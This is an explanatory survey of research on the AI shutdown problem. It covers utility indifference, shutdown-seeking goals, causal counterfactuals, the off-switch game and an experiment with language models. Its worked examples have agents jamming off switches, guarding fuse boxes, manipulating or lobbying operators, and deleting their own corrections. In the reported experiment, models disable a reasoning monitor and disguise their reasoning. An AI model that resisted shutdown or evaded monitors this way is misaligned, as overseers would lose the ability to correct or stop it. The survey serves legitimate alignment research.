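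*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the dilemma with an agent on a grid. To reach its target, the agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. If designers penalise refusing a request, the agent does best by detouring to the button. If they reward accepting one, it does best by crossing the tile repeatedly until a request comes.

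### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, would set the payoff for shutdown high on purpose. They propose AIs whose only final goal is to shut down. People would make such an AI useful by blocking its access to its off switch until it has done some work. For example, they might lock the switch in a safe that can be opened only by cracking a code. An AI that learned to hack would then open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is easier to define and to reward in training than a goal such as human flourishing. And an agent told to make a thousand paperclips may keep using resources to check that it has succeeded, which an agent that has shut down can't do.

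*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) gives an AI that can't reach its off switch the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what a program can reach. The switch lies between them, and the inner sandbox is weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it. Designers might, for instance, set up a public web page that shuts the AI down at the first visit. An AI that gained free access to the web, or learned to talk people into visiting pages, could then quickly get itself shut down.

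An obvious objection, from Theorem 2, is that an AI that can't reach the switch has reason to frighten people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that manipulation would show that people had built the barriers badly, and that a shutdown leaves them free to try again. If an AI that should draw cute animals draws disturbing pictures to provoke a shutdown, its designers can arrange to respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting its computing power until it is nearly off and too weak to manipulate anyone. Doing the work would then be the faster way to reach its goal of being shut down. This seems a fair answer for disturbing pictures. For serious harm, it works only if the AI believes that frightened operators would stop short of switching it off completely, and the first attempt could do more harm than people can accept.

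Conitzer is also cautious about the idea. After a shutdown, people might simply restart the AI behind a stronger barrier, and keep doing so until the safeguard was useless. His informal proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous AI this way needs four assumptions:

- Below every dangerous level of ability is a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People test an AI at such a level before they build a dangerous one.
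- That AI escapes and presses the switch at once.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer notes that an EDT or FDT agent might help similar AIs shut down before shutting itself down, because they would then probably do the same for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 60% chance of shutting itself down, that help from similar agents would raise this to 80%, and that helping them would lower its chance by 5 percentage points. A CDT agent considers only the 5-point reduction, so it doesn't help. An EDT or FDT agent that expects the others to choose as it does helps, because it expects a 75% chance if it helps and 60% if it doesn't. Conitzer suggests that giving the agent the goal of shutting down without help from other AIs might remove this incentive.

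Training could also produce a goal slightly different from the intended one. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that comes to care about pressing the button and disables the shutdown mechanism so that it can keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that learns to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake and stays on to keep taking them.

### Deriving the correcting payment

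Utility indifference aims for an agent that gains nothing from causing a press or preventing one. Since the right payoff depends on what the agent has done and how its work is going, the designers replace the fixed payoff with a payment f(a1) that depends on its first act. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the agent gets U_N if there is no press and U_S + f(a1) if there is one. The payment has to make the two cases equally good in expectation:

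E[U_N | no press ; a1] = E[U_S + f(a1) | press ; a1]

Once the agent has chosen a1, the payment is a constant, so it can come out of the expectation:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press ; a1] − E[U_S | press ; a1]

The first term compensates the agent for the normal utility it would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second subtracts the shutdown utility it expects to gain, so it has no reason to cause a press.

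The designers can compute f from this definition, even though it looks circular. The expectations depend on the agent's second act, which depends on its combined utility function, which contains f. But f is the same for every second act, so it can't change which one is best. After a press, the agent picks whichever act maximises U_S, and the designers can work out which act that is before they compute f.

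For the parcel machine, let U_S be 10 if it shuts down after a press and 0 if it carries on. Suppose jamming now fails one time in a hundred, and a persuasive message to the operators takes as long as sorting 5 parcels.

| First act | Chance of a press | Parcels if no press | Payment f | Value without f | Value with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.20 | 1,000 | 990 | 802 | 1,000 |
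| Send the message | 0.05 | 995 | 985 | 945.75 | 995 |
| Jam the switch | 0.01 | 950 | 940 | 940.6 | 950 |
| Throw parcels | 0.60 | 950 | 940 | 386 | 950 |

The machine sends the message if there is no payment, but the payment makes it leave the switch alone, because sending the message would then mean 5 fewer parcels and bring no benefit. If someone presses the switch, the machine gets 10 + 990 = 1,000 for shutting down and 990 for carrying on, so it shuts down.

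After a press, the agent acts exactly as a U_S maximiser would (Theorem 3). It always prefers the first act with the higher E[U_N | no press ; a1], so it won't give up even one parcel to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). It chooses its first act as a maximiser of normal utility would if it were sure no press was coming, and it keeps maximising normal utility if none comes (Theorem 5). The theorems don't cover whether the operators will know when to press.

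They also give the agent no reason to leave the switch alone when it loses nothing by manipulation, because a message that lost it no parcels would tie with silence. When Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, he relied on interference usually setting the AI back in some way. In his post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an AI's plan to take over has a 1% chance of failing if it ignores the person with the detonator and a 2% chance if it also takes control of that person. Once the AI values an explosion as highly as success, it prefers the simpler plan, and people can blow it up. A commenter objected that the AI would still avoid alarming anyone who might stop it by other means, so it would look cooperative until it could defeat every countermeasure except the explosives. Armstrong conceded that the explosives might make little difference in that case.

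Another commenter asked why designers who understood a utility function well enough to correct it would need a correction. Armstrong answered that people can have a utility function written out and still be unable to foresee what an agent will do with it, and that the correction is much simpler than the function. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that designers could get the exact balance in practice, and think that doing so would be considerably harder than training an agent to seek shutdown.

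### Subagents and spare parts

Suppose the machine is writing software for a fleet of forklifts. Writing the code that stops them after a press would take as long as sorting one parcel. If the machine skips that code, the forklifts will keep driving after a press, a disaster that has a value of −1,000,000 under U_S.

If the machine does the work, it expects 999 parcels without a press and a shutdown utility of 10 with one, so f is 989. If it skips the work, it expects 1,000 parcels without a press and −1,000,000 with one, so f is 1,001,000. Adding f offsets the whole disaster, so the machine expects 1,000 if it skips the work and 999 if it does it. Theorem 6 states the general result that the agent prefers an act that is even slightly better in normal utility, no matter how much worse it is in shutdown utility.

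Soares and colleagues trace this to a conflict between two of their requirements. They want an agent that maximises normal utility until someone presses the button, but such an agent gains nothing from forklifts that stop. Telling the agent to preserve shutdown above all else would be no better, because it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson consider subagents a smaller problem than this suggests. An AI that builds another AI risks losing control of it, just as people do, so the parent has its own reason to make the subagent safe. That helps if the subagent might harm the parent's project. But the forklifts do exactly what the machine wants while it is running, and the payment covers any damage they do after the button is pressed.

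*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the agent may even gain by removing its own button. In the paper's example, an AI can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. People know which value the risky act has and advise the AI. One AI in ten has a sign error in its reward function and takes the risky act whatever they advise. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5. If the risky path leads past a shutdown button that the AI has to obey, people can steer a working AI to the safe act and shut down a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

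Carey then adds a path around the button. A large reward for shutdown makes both faulty and working AIs shut down, so neither is of any use. A naive form of utility indifference rewards the AI for shutting down with as much as it would have expected to earn from the button onwards. If the detour would leave the faulty AI slightly worse off, it passes the button and shuts down when told. But if the detour would leave it slightly better off, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it goes around the button and the average outcome is a loss again.

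The payment f(a1) has the same weakness. If the parcel machine could sort 3 more parcels by stripping its button for parts, it would compare 1,003 with 1,000 and do so, even if the button then hardly ever worked. Carey considers making the AI indifferent between the detour and the button, but then its preferences wouldn't determine what it does. Letting people break the tie would leave them to make every decision that affects the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous system.

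### The coin and the arm

The payment compares a press with no press by conditioning, and an agent can exploit this. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets a normal utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. By Theorem 4, it needs only to compare the expected normal utility given no press:

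- Watch: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- Build the arm: 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent collects a payment that brings its total to 10. So the agent builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely. If an arm that presses the button on heads already exists, the agent removes it, because it expects 0 with the arm and 5 without it.

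People can take the place of the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that its operators press the button. If the operators tend to press it when the agent receives what it considers very good news, the agent has a reason to change them.

In a more extreme example of the fault, a commenter on Armstrong's post imagines a lottery ticket that loses 1 with 99% probability and wins 99 with 1% probability, so it is worth 0 on average. An agent that buys the ticket and arranges to die if it loses will have won whenever it survives. Conditioning on survival therefore values the plan at 99, though the agent dies 99 times out of 100. The plan would still be valued at 99 if the loss were 50 instead of 1, though the ticket would then be worth −48.51 on average.

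As with the smudged labels, the agent is managing the news, much as an EDT agent would. The arm raises the probability of heads given no press from 0.5 to 1 but leaves the probability of heads at 0.5. Building the arm affects the press only causally, so CDT, EDT and FDT agents with this objective all calculate a value of 5 without the arm and 10 with it, and they build it. An objective that set the press by intervention would give 5 for both acts.

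Armstrong's evidential counterfactual, in which the agent behaves as if the probability of a press had stayed at its default, has a closely related fault. Suppose the default is one-half, and that after a press the agent gets a new reward of 8 or 0 with equal probability. Presses then contribute 0.5 × 4 = 2 to its expected score. If the agent blocks every press that would bring 0, presses become half as frequent, and its actual expected reward from them is still 0.25 × 8 = 2. But the objective still weights presses at one-half, so their contribution to the score rises to 0.5 × 8 = 4. With f(a1), the agent can raise its score this way only in the cases without a press, since the payment cancels any change in expected shutdown utility.

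Keeping the overall chance of a press constant would not solve the problem. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows why, using an agent that learns its values by asking people. The agent is equally unsure whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can make three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it makes three of the easier thing, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it expects people to answer that the harder thing is right, asking has an expected utility of only 1, so it avoids the question. Asking would leave the overall chance that cakes are right at 50%, but would change that chance given that cakes are easier. Armstrong therefore requires that the agent's actions leave the probabilities of its future values unchanged given any fact. An arm that pressed the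 button on tails and blocked it on heads would break the same condition, even if the button previously had a 50% chance of being pressed at random.

The payment is safer when the change of goal comes at a fixed time. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's wristband example, a payment cancels whatever the robot expects to earn at the bar when it moves there from the door. Giving everyone a wristband is then worth about −0.005 per visitor and judging by appearance about −0.003, so the robot judges by appearance, and it still serves drinks after the move. The change comes whatever the robot does, so it can't manage the news by choosing actions that make the change seem more or less likely. However, the payment isn't stable, because the robot would lose nothing by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest fixing this by cancelling slightly less than the full amount.

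In *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017), the common element of these methods is a payment equal to the difference between two expected values. They differ in which two values they compare. Armstrong's original proposal of 2010 used a quantum measurement, X, that decides whether the detonator works. It gives a world where the detonator works the utility

u − U(E1) + U(E0)

where u is the world's original utility, and U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of worlds with the same history up to X in which the detonator works and fails. Armstrong advised using a quantum event so that the AI couldn't change its probability, and so that the formula would never have to average over impossible worlds.

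He answered the lottery objection the same way. By the time of the measurement, the ticket has already lost, so dying is worth the same as surviving with a losing ticket, which is −1. The plan is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, and the commenter withdrew the objection. *Indifference utility functions* applies the idea to a button by comparing a press that works with a press that fails. This also makes the arm useless. A failed press after tails leaves the agent with 0, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. But such an agent still acts as if the button or detonator were sure to fail, and would bet on that at any odds.

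## Setting the press by intervention: causal indifference

The agent built an arm to press its own button because its objective counted only the cases where the button happened to stay up, and the arm let it choose which cases those were. Causal indifference instead scores the agent on worlds where something beyond its control sets the button, so it gains nothing by influencing the press.

### Taylor's three-sided die

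The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor worked out a simple version with a hidden three-sided die. With a tiny probability ε, the die blocks the button, which then stays up even if somebody pushes it. With the same probability, the die pushes the button down by itself. Otherwise it does nothing and the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die. It gets q × U_N if the die blocked the button, (1 − q) × U_S if the die pushed it, and 0 in all other cases, where q is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Apart from the constant factor ε, it therefore maximises

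q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)]

In the coin-and-arm case, normal utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the die blocks the button, an arm that tries to press it on tails has no effect, and the coin still lands tails half the time. Watching the coin and building the arm both have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent won't build the arm if doing so takes any effort.

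The agent still obeys an ordinary press, although its objective gives no weight to ordinary presses. When it sees the button go down, its objective counts only the case where the die pushed the button, so it maximises shutdown utility.

Before the agent sees the button, it has to do well on both terms of the sum. This gives it a reason to keep its subagents under control, which utility indifference did not. The machine from the earlier example could save the time needed to sort one parcel by leaving the stop code out of its forklifts, but its shutdown utility would be −1,000,000 if they kept driving after a press. With q at one-half, writing the code is worth 0.5 × 999 + 0.5 × 10 = 504.5, and skipping it is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = −499,500. The machine writes the code, and would do so even if shutdown had a weight of only 1 in 100,000. Taylor also expects the agent to gather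 resources early and to put off important decisions until it has seen the button, because it doesn't know which utility function to serve before then.

With q at one-half, the machine prepares for shutdown as if it had a 50% chance of happening, even if the true chance is one in a thousand. Taylor and Chris Olah considered matching the weights to the true chance, so that the agent looks for an act that is best given the chance of a press that the act itself produces. If the objective conditions on the press, there may be no such act. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 10%. A promise to press the button only if the asteroid hits then seems to cut the chance of a hit to 10%. But the promise raises the true chance of a press to 99%, which makes it seem better to promise a press only if the asteroid misses. That promise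 lowers the true chance of a press to 1%, and the first promise seems better again. If the objective intervenes on the press, neither promise seems to change the chance of a hit.

### Bad bets and cut power

Taylor describes two ways the design fails. The first is that the agent makes bad bets. Suppose the parcel machine's operators try to press the button on one day in five. If the button stays up, they almost certainly didn't try. But the machine counts only the days when the die blocked the button, and on one in five of those days they did try. A stranger offers a bet in which the machine gains 10 parcels if the operators tried and loses 1 parcel if they didn't. The machine values this bet at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 parcels and accepts it whenever the button stays up, though it will lose a parcel almost every time. The machine may correctly estimate that the die hardly ever blocks the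 button, but its score depends only on the days when the die does block it.

The other failure is more dangerous. Operators who press a button and see nothing happen will try something else, such as cutting the power. So on days when the die blocks the button, leaving everything alone yields an expected 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800 parcels. If the machine can guard the fuse box in the time it takes to sort 50 parcels, guarding it yields 950. These figures match the original parcel example, with the fuse box in place of the switch.

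The machine again gains a lot by persuading the operators not to want a shutdown, even though it gains nothing by preventing a button press. If a message that takes as long as sorting 5 parcels lowers the chance that they want a shutdown from 0.2 to 0.05, sending it has an expected value of 0.95 × 995 = 945.25. The operators could promise not to cut the power if the button failed, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic.

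Both failures arise because setting the button from outside breaks the link between its state and what people want. People who chose not to press it are usually content, but the objective treats alarmed people whose press had no effect as if they were those contented people. Conditioning keeps the link, but the agent can then exploit it, as it did with the arm. Taylor suspected that a better method would avoid the causal counterfactual, but was unsure whether one existed.

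### Two counterfactuals for the wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent can change its probability and unriggable if it can't. In their concert example, whether a visitor has a wristband is riggable, but the visitor's age is not. Half the visitors are adults, and two-thirds look their age. At the door, the robot loses 1 if it asks for ID. A human checks a random 1% of visitors and corrects any mistake the robot has made, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake caught. Later, at the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

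In Proposition 6, if only the reward at the door counts, giving a wristband to a visitor who looks adult is worth −1/300, refusing them one is worth −2/300, and asking for ID is worth −1, so the robot decides by how old the visitor looks. It gives everyone a wristband only when the reward at the bar also counts.

The policy counterfactual makes the reward for drinks depend on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had followed a fixed default policy, here checking everyone's ID. The robot doesn't have to follow this policy, which has an expected reward of −1. Since ID checks are always right, the visitors who would have had a wristband are exactly the adults. Giving a drink to someone who looks adult therefore has an expected reward of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and giving one to someone who looks underage has an expected reward of −1/3, whether or not they are actually wearing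 a wristband. The robot therefore gives wristbands and drinks only to visitors it believes are adults (Proposition 9).

For an off switch, the corresponding question is whether people would have pressed it if the agent had followed the default policy. Relying on this hypothetical press removes the reward for manipulating people, but Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it also denies them actual control. If the agent does something alarming and its operators press the button, they may be reacting to something that would never have happened under the default policy. The agent would then have no reason to shut down, even though people want a switch for cases like this.

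The causal counterfactual, the remedy that relies on the human's random ID checks, keeps that control. It replaces the riggable event with two unriggable ones. The agent can't distinguish one of them from the riggable event happening, or the other from it not happening. In the example, the two events are that the human checked the visitor and found an adult, and that the human checked and found someone underage. Drinks count only for visitors the human checked. For a visitor who looks adult, giving a wristband risks 1/300 at the door and earns 2/300 at the bar, a net gain of 1/300, while refusing one yields 0. For a visitor who looks underage, giving a wristband yields −1/300 and refusing one yields 0. The robot therefore goes back to judging by age (Proposition 12).

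Taylor's die has the same structure, with blocked and forced presses as the two unriggable events. But the die overrules the operators, so the days that count are not a fair sample of all days, whereas the visitors who count are a fair sample because the person checking ID still reads a real ID. To get the robot's good result with an off switch, designers would need a random sample of honest verdicts that the agent had no chance to influence, which is hard to arrange when the people giving the verdicts have been working alongside it.

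### Translating the weights

Armstrong also proposed weight translation, a method that uses the true probabilities. The agent may learn from observations which utility function to serve, but it has to cancel any change that its own act causes in the expected weights.

Suppose the button initially has a 1/2 chance of being pressed, so the machine's expected weights on normal utility and shutdown utility are 1/2 each. The machine then does something that raises the chance of a press to 3/4. It puts all its weight on normal utility if nobody presses the button, but if somebody does, it puts only 2/3 on shutdown utility and keeps 1/3 on normal utility. Its expected weight on shutdown utility is still 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

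This stops the agent from making the bad bets, because it never acts as if an unlikely event were likely. It also makes arms and lottery schemes useless. An agent might arrange to keep its present goal only if it wins a one-in-a-million lottery, but it would expect to lose, and after losing it would still have almost half its weight on that goal. The method also distinguishes learning about a press from influencing it. If the agent merely finds out that people have decided to press the button, the weights move all the way.

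It has a serious weakness as an off switch, though, because the machine may carry on after the press if enough work remains. Suppose that it could still sort 1,000 parcels after the press, and that shutting down is worth 10 in shutdown utility. With the weights above, shutting down counts for 2/3 × 10 ≈ 6.7 and carrying on for 1/3 × 1,000 ≈ 333, so the machine carries on. Armstrong accepts that an agent can end up with a goal that people did not choose, but he expects that it will usually avoid this because it will tend to get more reward when people agree with its goal. Usually avoiding it may be enough for an agent choosing between two useful jobs, but a single lapse could disable an emergency stop.

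### Holtman's payment and planning world

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, returns to a correcting payment but calculates it at the moment of the press:

f = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Here x is the state of the world at that moment, V_N(x) is what an agent with the normal reward could still expect to earn from there, and V_S(x) is the same for an agent with the shutdown reward. Both values start from the same state, so the agent can't gain by arranging for good news to come in one case and bad news in the other. If an arm presses the button after the coin lands tails, the payment compensates the agent for a world that is already worth 0, so the arm is again worth nothing to it.

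Holtman tested the payment in a simulated car factory. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each before the press and −2 each after it, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each throughout. People press the button after six steps unless the agent lobbies them to delay, which means building one fewer car. Without the payment, the agent lobbies, and if each round of lobbying delays the press by two steps, nobody presses the button during the 25-step run. With the payment, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric ones, however effective its lobbying would have been.

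The payment also makes the agent plan as if nobody will press the button. In one run, it upgrades its petrol line just before the press and never uses the upgrade. In another, it won't give up a single car to protect the equipment it will need to build electric cars. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 for any state from which an agent with the shutdown reward could not earn a set minimum. The agent then protects the equipment. When it can build a subagent to run a second petrol line, it chooses one that obeys a stop signal over an equally expensive one that doesn't. But the penalty doesn't apply to a subagent that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars.

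John Wentworth, who wrote *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) with David Lorell, objects that before a press Holtman's agent would prefer successors that resist shutdown. A commenter replies that with the payment alone the agent is indifferent, and that the penalty makes it choose the obedient successor, as the simulations show. Wentworth and the commenter seem to have different successors in mind. Holtman's subagent waits for a stop signal from the main agent. An agent with the normal reward would never send that signal, so the subagent's obedience has no effect on V_N. Wentworth's example is a machine that watches the button directly. After a press, it would switch to electric cars whatever the main agent wanted, which lowers V_N. With the payment alone, the agent would therefore prefer a machine that ignored the button, and only the penalty could change that preference.

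Holtman proves that the agent with both terms behaves as intended before and after a press, under several conditions. One is that keeping its reward function intact is always among its best options. This can fail without further protection, and the simulated agent then deletes its payment for a bribe of six petrol cars. Another is that the world responds in the same way whichever reward function the agent has. That excludes overseers who read the agent's goals and treat it accordingly, and with them many of the cases where CDT, EDT and FDT disagree. Holtman also gives a more complex version that doesn't need the second condition.

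In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) keeps the reward the same and changes the world in which the agent plans. The agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses the model to build a planning world where the stop button has no effect on it. It works out the best action in that world and performs it in the real one, so it has no direct reason to guard the button. A separate rule stops the agent for good if somebody presses the button, if the agent has run for a set time, or if the utility it expects in the planning world exceeds a limit, which would suggest that its power had suddenly grown.

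The agent can still have indirect reasons to interfere with the button, as it did with the fuse box. Holtman imagines an agent that makes paperclips and considers threatening people until they help. Its planning world contains realistic people, and the model may predict that threats work better if the agent first blocks their way to the button. The agent would then block it in the real world too. If overseers could always reach the button first, the plan would no longer be worthwhile. If the plan were almost sure to work, its expected utility might exceed the limit, which would stop the agent before it began. Holtman doesn't claim that these defences remove all the risk, and recommends using several at once.

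### Two planners with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell's own proposal puts the two terms of Taylor's sum into separate planners inside one agent. One planner maximises E[U_N | do(no press)] and the other maximises E[U_S | do(press)]. If either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead. Each planner acts as if it were certain of the button's state, so it expects to lose nothing by agreeing to give the other full control if the button turns out the other way. Until the button's state is known, the agent takes only actions that both planners rate at least as good as the default. The shutdown planner would therefore veto forklifts that kept driving after a press.

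A commenter tried to show that both planners would agree to manipulate the button, using three equally likely scenarios. Somebody presses the button in the first, nobody does in the second, and both planners get 0 in each. In the third, the agent wins a lottery and gains control of the button, an outcome worth 6 to the normal planner and −6 to the shutdown planner. If the agent then leaves the button unpressed rather than pressing it, the normal planner's average over the unpressed cases rises from 0 to 3, and the shutdown planner's average over the pressed cases rises from −3 to 0. Wentworth replied that this calculation conditions on the button. If the planners intervene on the button instead, their averages over all three scenarios are 2 and −2 whatever the agent does. The commenter withdrew the objection.

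Other objections were harder to answer. The same commenter noted that neither planner wants people to have access to the button. Both depend entirely on reading its state correctly, so they might agree to lock it in a vault where nobody could interfere with the reading. Wentworth also confirmed that the shutdown planner would not veto the button's removal. The agent also makes the same bad bets as Taylor's. Wentworth suggested adding a third planner that bets using ordinary beliefs, but could not say whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

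The veto creates other problems. If the default is to do nothing and that satisfies the shutdown planner, the planner will veto everything. Another commenter considered an investment that loses 1 in the first step and earns 10 in every later step. A planner that is sure of an early shutdown expects only the loss. Wentworth answered that its utility function need not count such losses. Each planner could also threaten to veto everything unless it got a larger share of control.

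Wentworth expects the design to share CDT's usual problems in cases like Newcomb's. If overseers simulated the agent and its button before deciding, intervening only on the physical button would leave the simulated one unchanged. He suggests following FDT and setting the button in every simulation as well.

### Letting the agent refuse for free

Hudson replaces the imagined intervention with an option that the agent really has. The corrigibility transformation first lets the agent refuse shutdown requests and other changes to its goal without penalty, so jamming the switch would be wasted effort. The designers then work out how much reward each action would bring under the original goal if the agent refused all requests. They give the agent that reward whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts. The agent receives the reward when it chooses the action, and it does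 not care about later rewards.

For the parcel machine, with a one-in-five chance of a press and a bonus of 1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone, refuse requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leave the switch alone, accept requests | 800 | 1,001 |
| Jam the switch, refuse requests | 950 | 950 |
| Jam the switch, accept requests | 950 | 951 |

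The machine leaves its switch alone and accepts requests. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no value on the agent's having a particular goal, and that it doesn't reduce performance before the first request. The performance result assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever the agent's goal, much as Holtman's proof did. An extension covers subagents by penalising every action that creates an incorrigible one, but it assumes that the designers already know which actions do so.

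In a small grid world, agents trained with the transformation usually switched off an unauthorised source of shutdown signals, left the authorised one working and obeyed it. Agents trained by the other methods almost never did this. In another grid world, where a request changed which fruit the agent should pick, a large reward for accepting changes worked about as well as the transformation.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when the instructions mentioned that they could. When the instructions described the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated about 90% of the time, as intended, because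 the transformation is meant to make a model accept correction without changing what it otherwise tries to do. So models can follow such a goal when they read it in a prompt, but Hudson has not yet trained a language model to have it.

The method works only if the machine can refuse to shut down without penalty. If the operators would cut the power to a machine that refused, refusing and leaving the fuse box alone would be worth 800, and refusing and guarding it would be worth 950. The transformation would copy those values, and the machine would guard the fuse box while accepting every request made through the button. Designers could make the power supply an authorised channel too, but they would then have to give the machine a way to refuse a power cut without penalty, and do the same for every other means of stopping it that people might try.

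## Making the agent unsure what people want: the off-switch game

The remedies so far assume an agent that knows its goal and loses something when people stop it, and they try to cancel that loss. The off-switch game instead assumes an agent that wants to serve a person but isn't sure what she wants. If she switches it off, she has probably seen something wrong with its plan. The agent may therefore achieve its own goal better by leaving her able to switch it off.

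### The rules and the basic result

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a robot and a human. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the human. She knows what U is but can't write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot wants whatever is best for her, and it moves first:

- If it acts, it carries out the plan without asking, perhaps after disabling its switch. The payoff is U.
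- If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0.
- If it defers, it proposes the plan and waits. The payoff is U if the human lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

Suppose the human is rational, so she approves the plan exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring then pays U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, which gives two comparisons:

- Deferring beats acting by P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the expected loss that the human prevents.
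- Deferring beats switching off by P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], the expected gain that she allows.

Neither quantity can be negative, so deferring is never worse. If the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, both quantities are positive and deferring is strictly best, however confident it is.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value of the booking from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Suppose Rob is more confident that Alice would approve and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is then worth 40 and asking is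 worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but the advantage of asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

Nobody has to calculate a correction to the robot's utility here, because the robot values the switch for what it can learn from it. But this works only if a press carries information about U. If lightning switched the robot off with some fixed probability, the robot would never gain by waiting for it instead of choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. A press forced by Taylor's hidden die also carries no information about U. A designer therefore can't simply add causal indifference to the off-switch game, because setting the press from outside would remove the evidence that gives the robot a reason to defer.

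### When the human makes mistakes

Alice might give the wrong answer because Rob mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Let ε be the probability of a wrong answer, whether or not she would like the hotel. For the confident Rob, asking is then worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking is still worth 40, so Rob asks only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The same calculation for the less confident Rob gives a much higher threshold:

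| Rob's range for the booking's value | Book | Ask | Rob asks if |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26ε | ε is below about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | ε is below about 1.2% |

For any positive error rate, a sufficiently confident robot will stop asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

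Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how sharply the human's decision responds to U. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. If the human is perfectly rational and the robot's belief about U has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, Δ is 2.42 − 1.59 = 0.83. Doubling the standard deviation raises Δ to 3.96. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is at the other extreme. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

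Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and allow any pattern of human error. They treat a human who errs as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite preferences, and find that the robot needs only five numbers:

- p, the probability that the plan is good
- g, its average value if it is good
- b, the average loss if it is bad
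- r₁, the probability that the human approves a good plan
- r₂, the probability that she rejects a bad one

Deferring is worth p × r₁ × g − (1 − p)(1 − r₂) × b, and acting is worth p × g − (1 − p) × b. Acting is therefore better when

p(1 − r₁) × g > (1 − p) × r₂ × b

In words, the robot acts if it expects to lose more from wrong rejections than it would save through right ones.

The formula implies that a robot can consult a careless supervisor but bypass a cautious one, even though the cautious one would stop its bad plans. Suppose Alice approves every good booking but catches only one bad booking in twenty. For the confident Rob, asking her is worth 40.5 − 0.1 × 0.95 × 5 = 40.025, so it keeps asking. If she instead catches every bad booking but also rejects one good booking in twenty, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 45 = 38.475, and Rob books without asking.

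Rob's incentive to ask Alice also depends on losing little or nothing by waiting for her answer. If waiting lowered the payoff by more than 0.5, the confident Rob would not wait even if Alice never erred.

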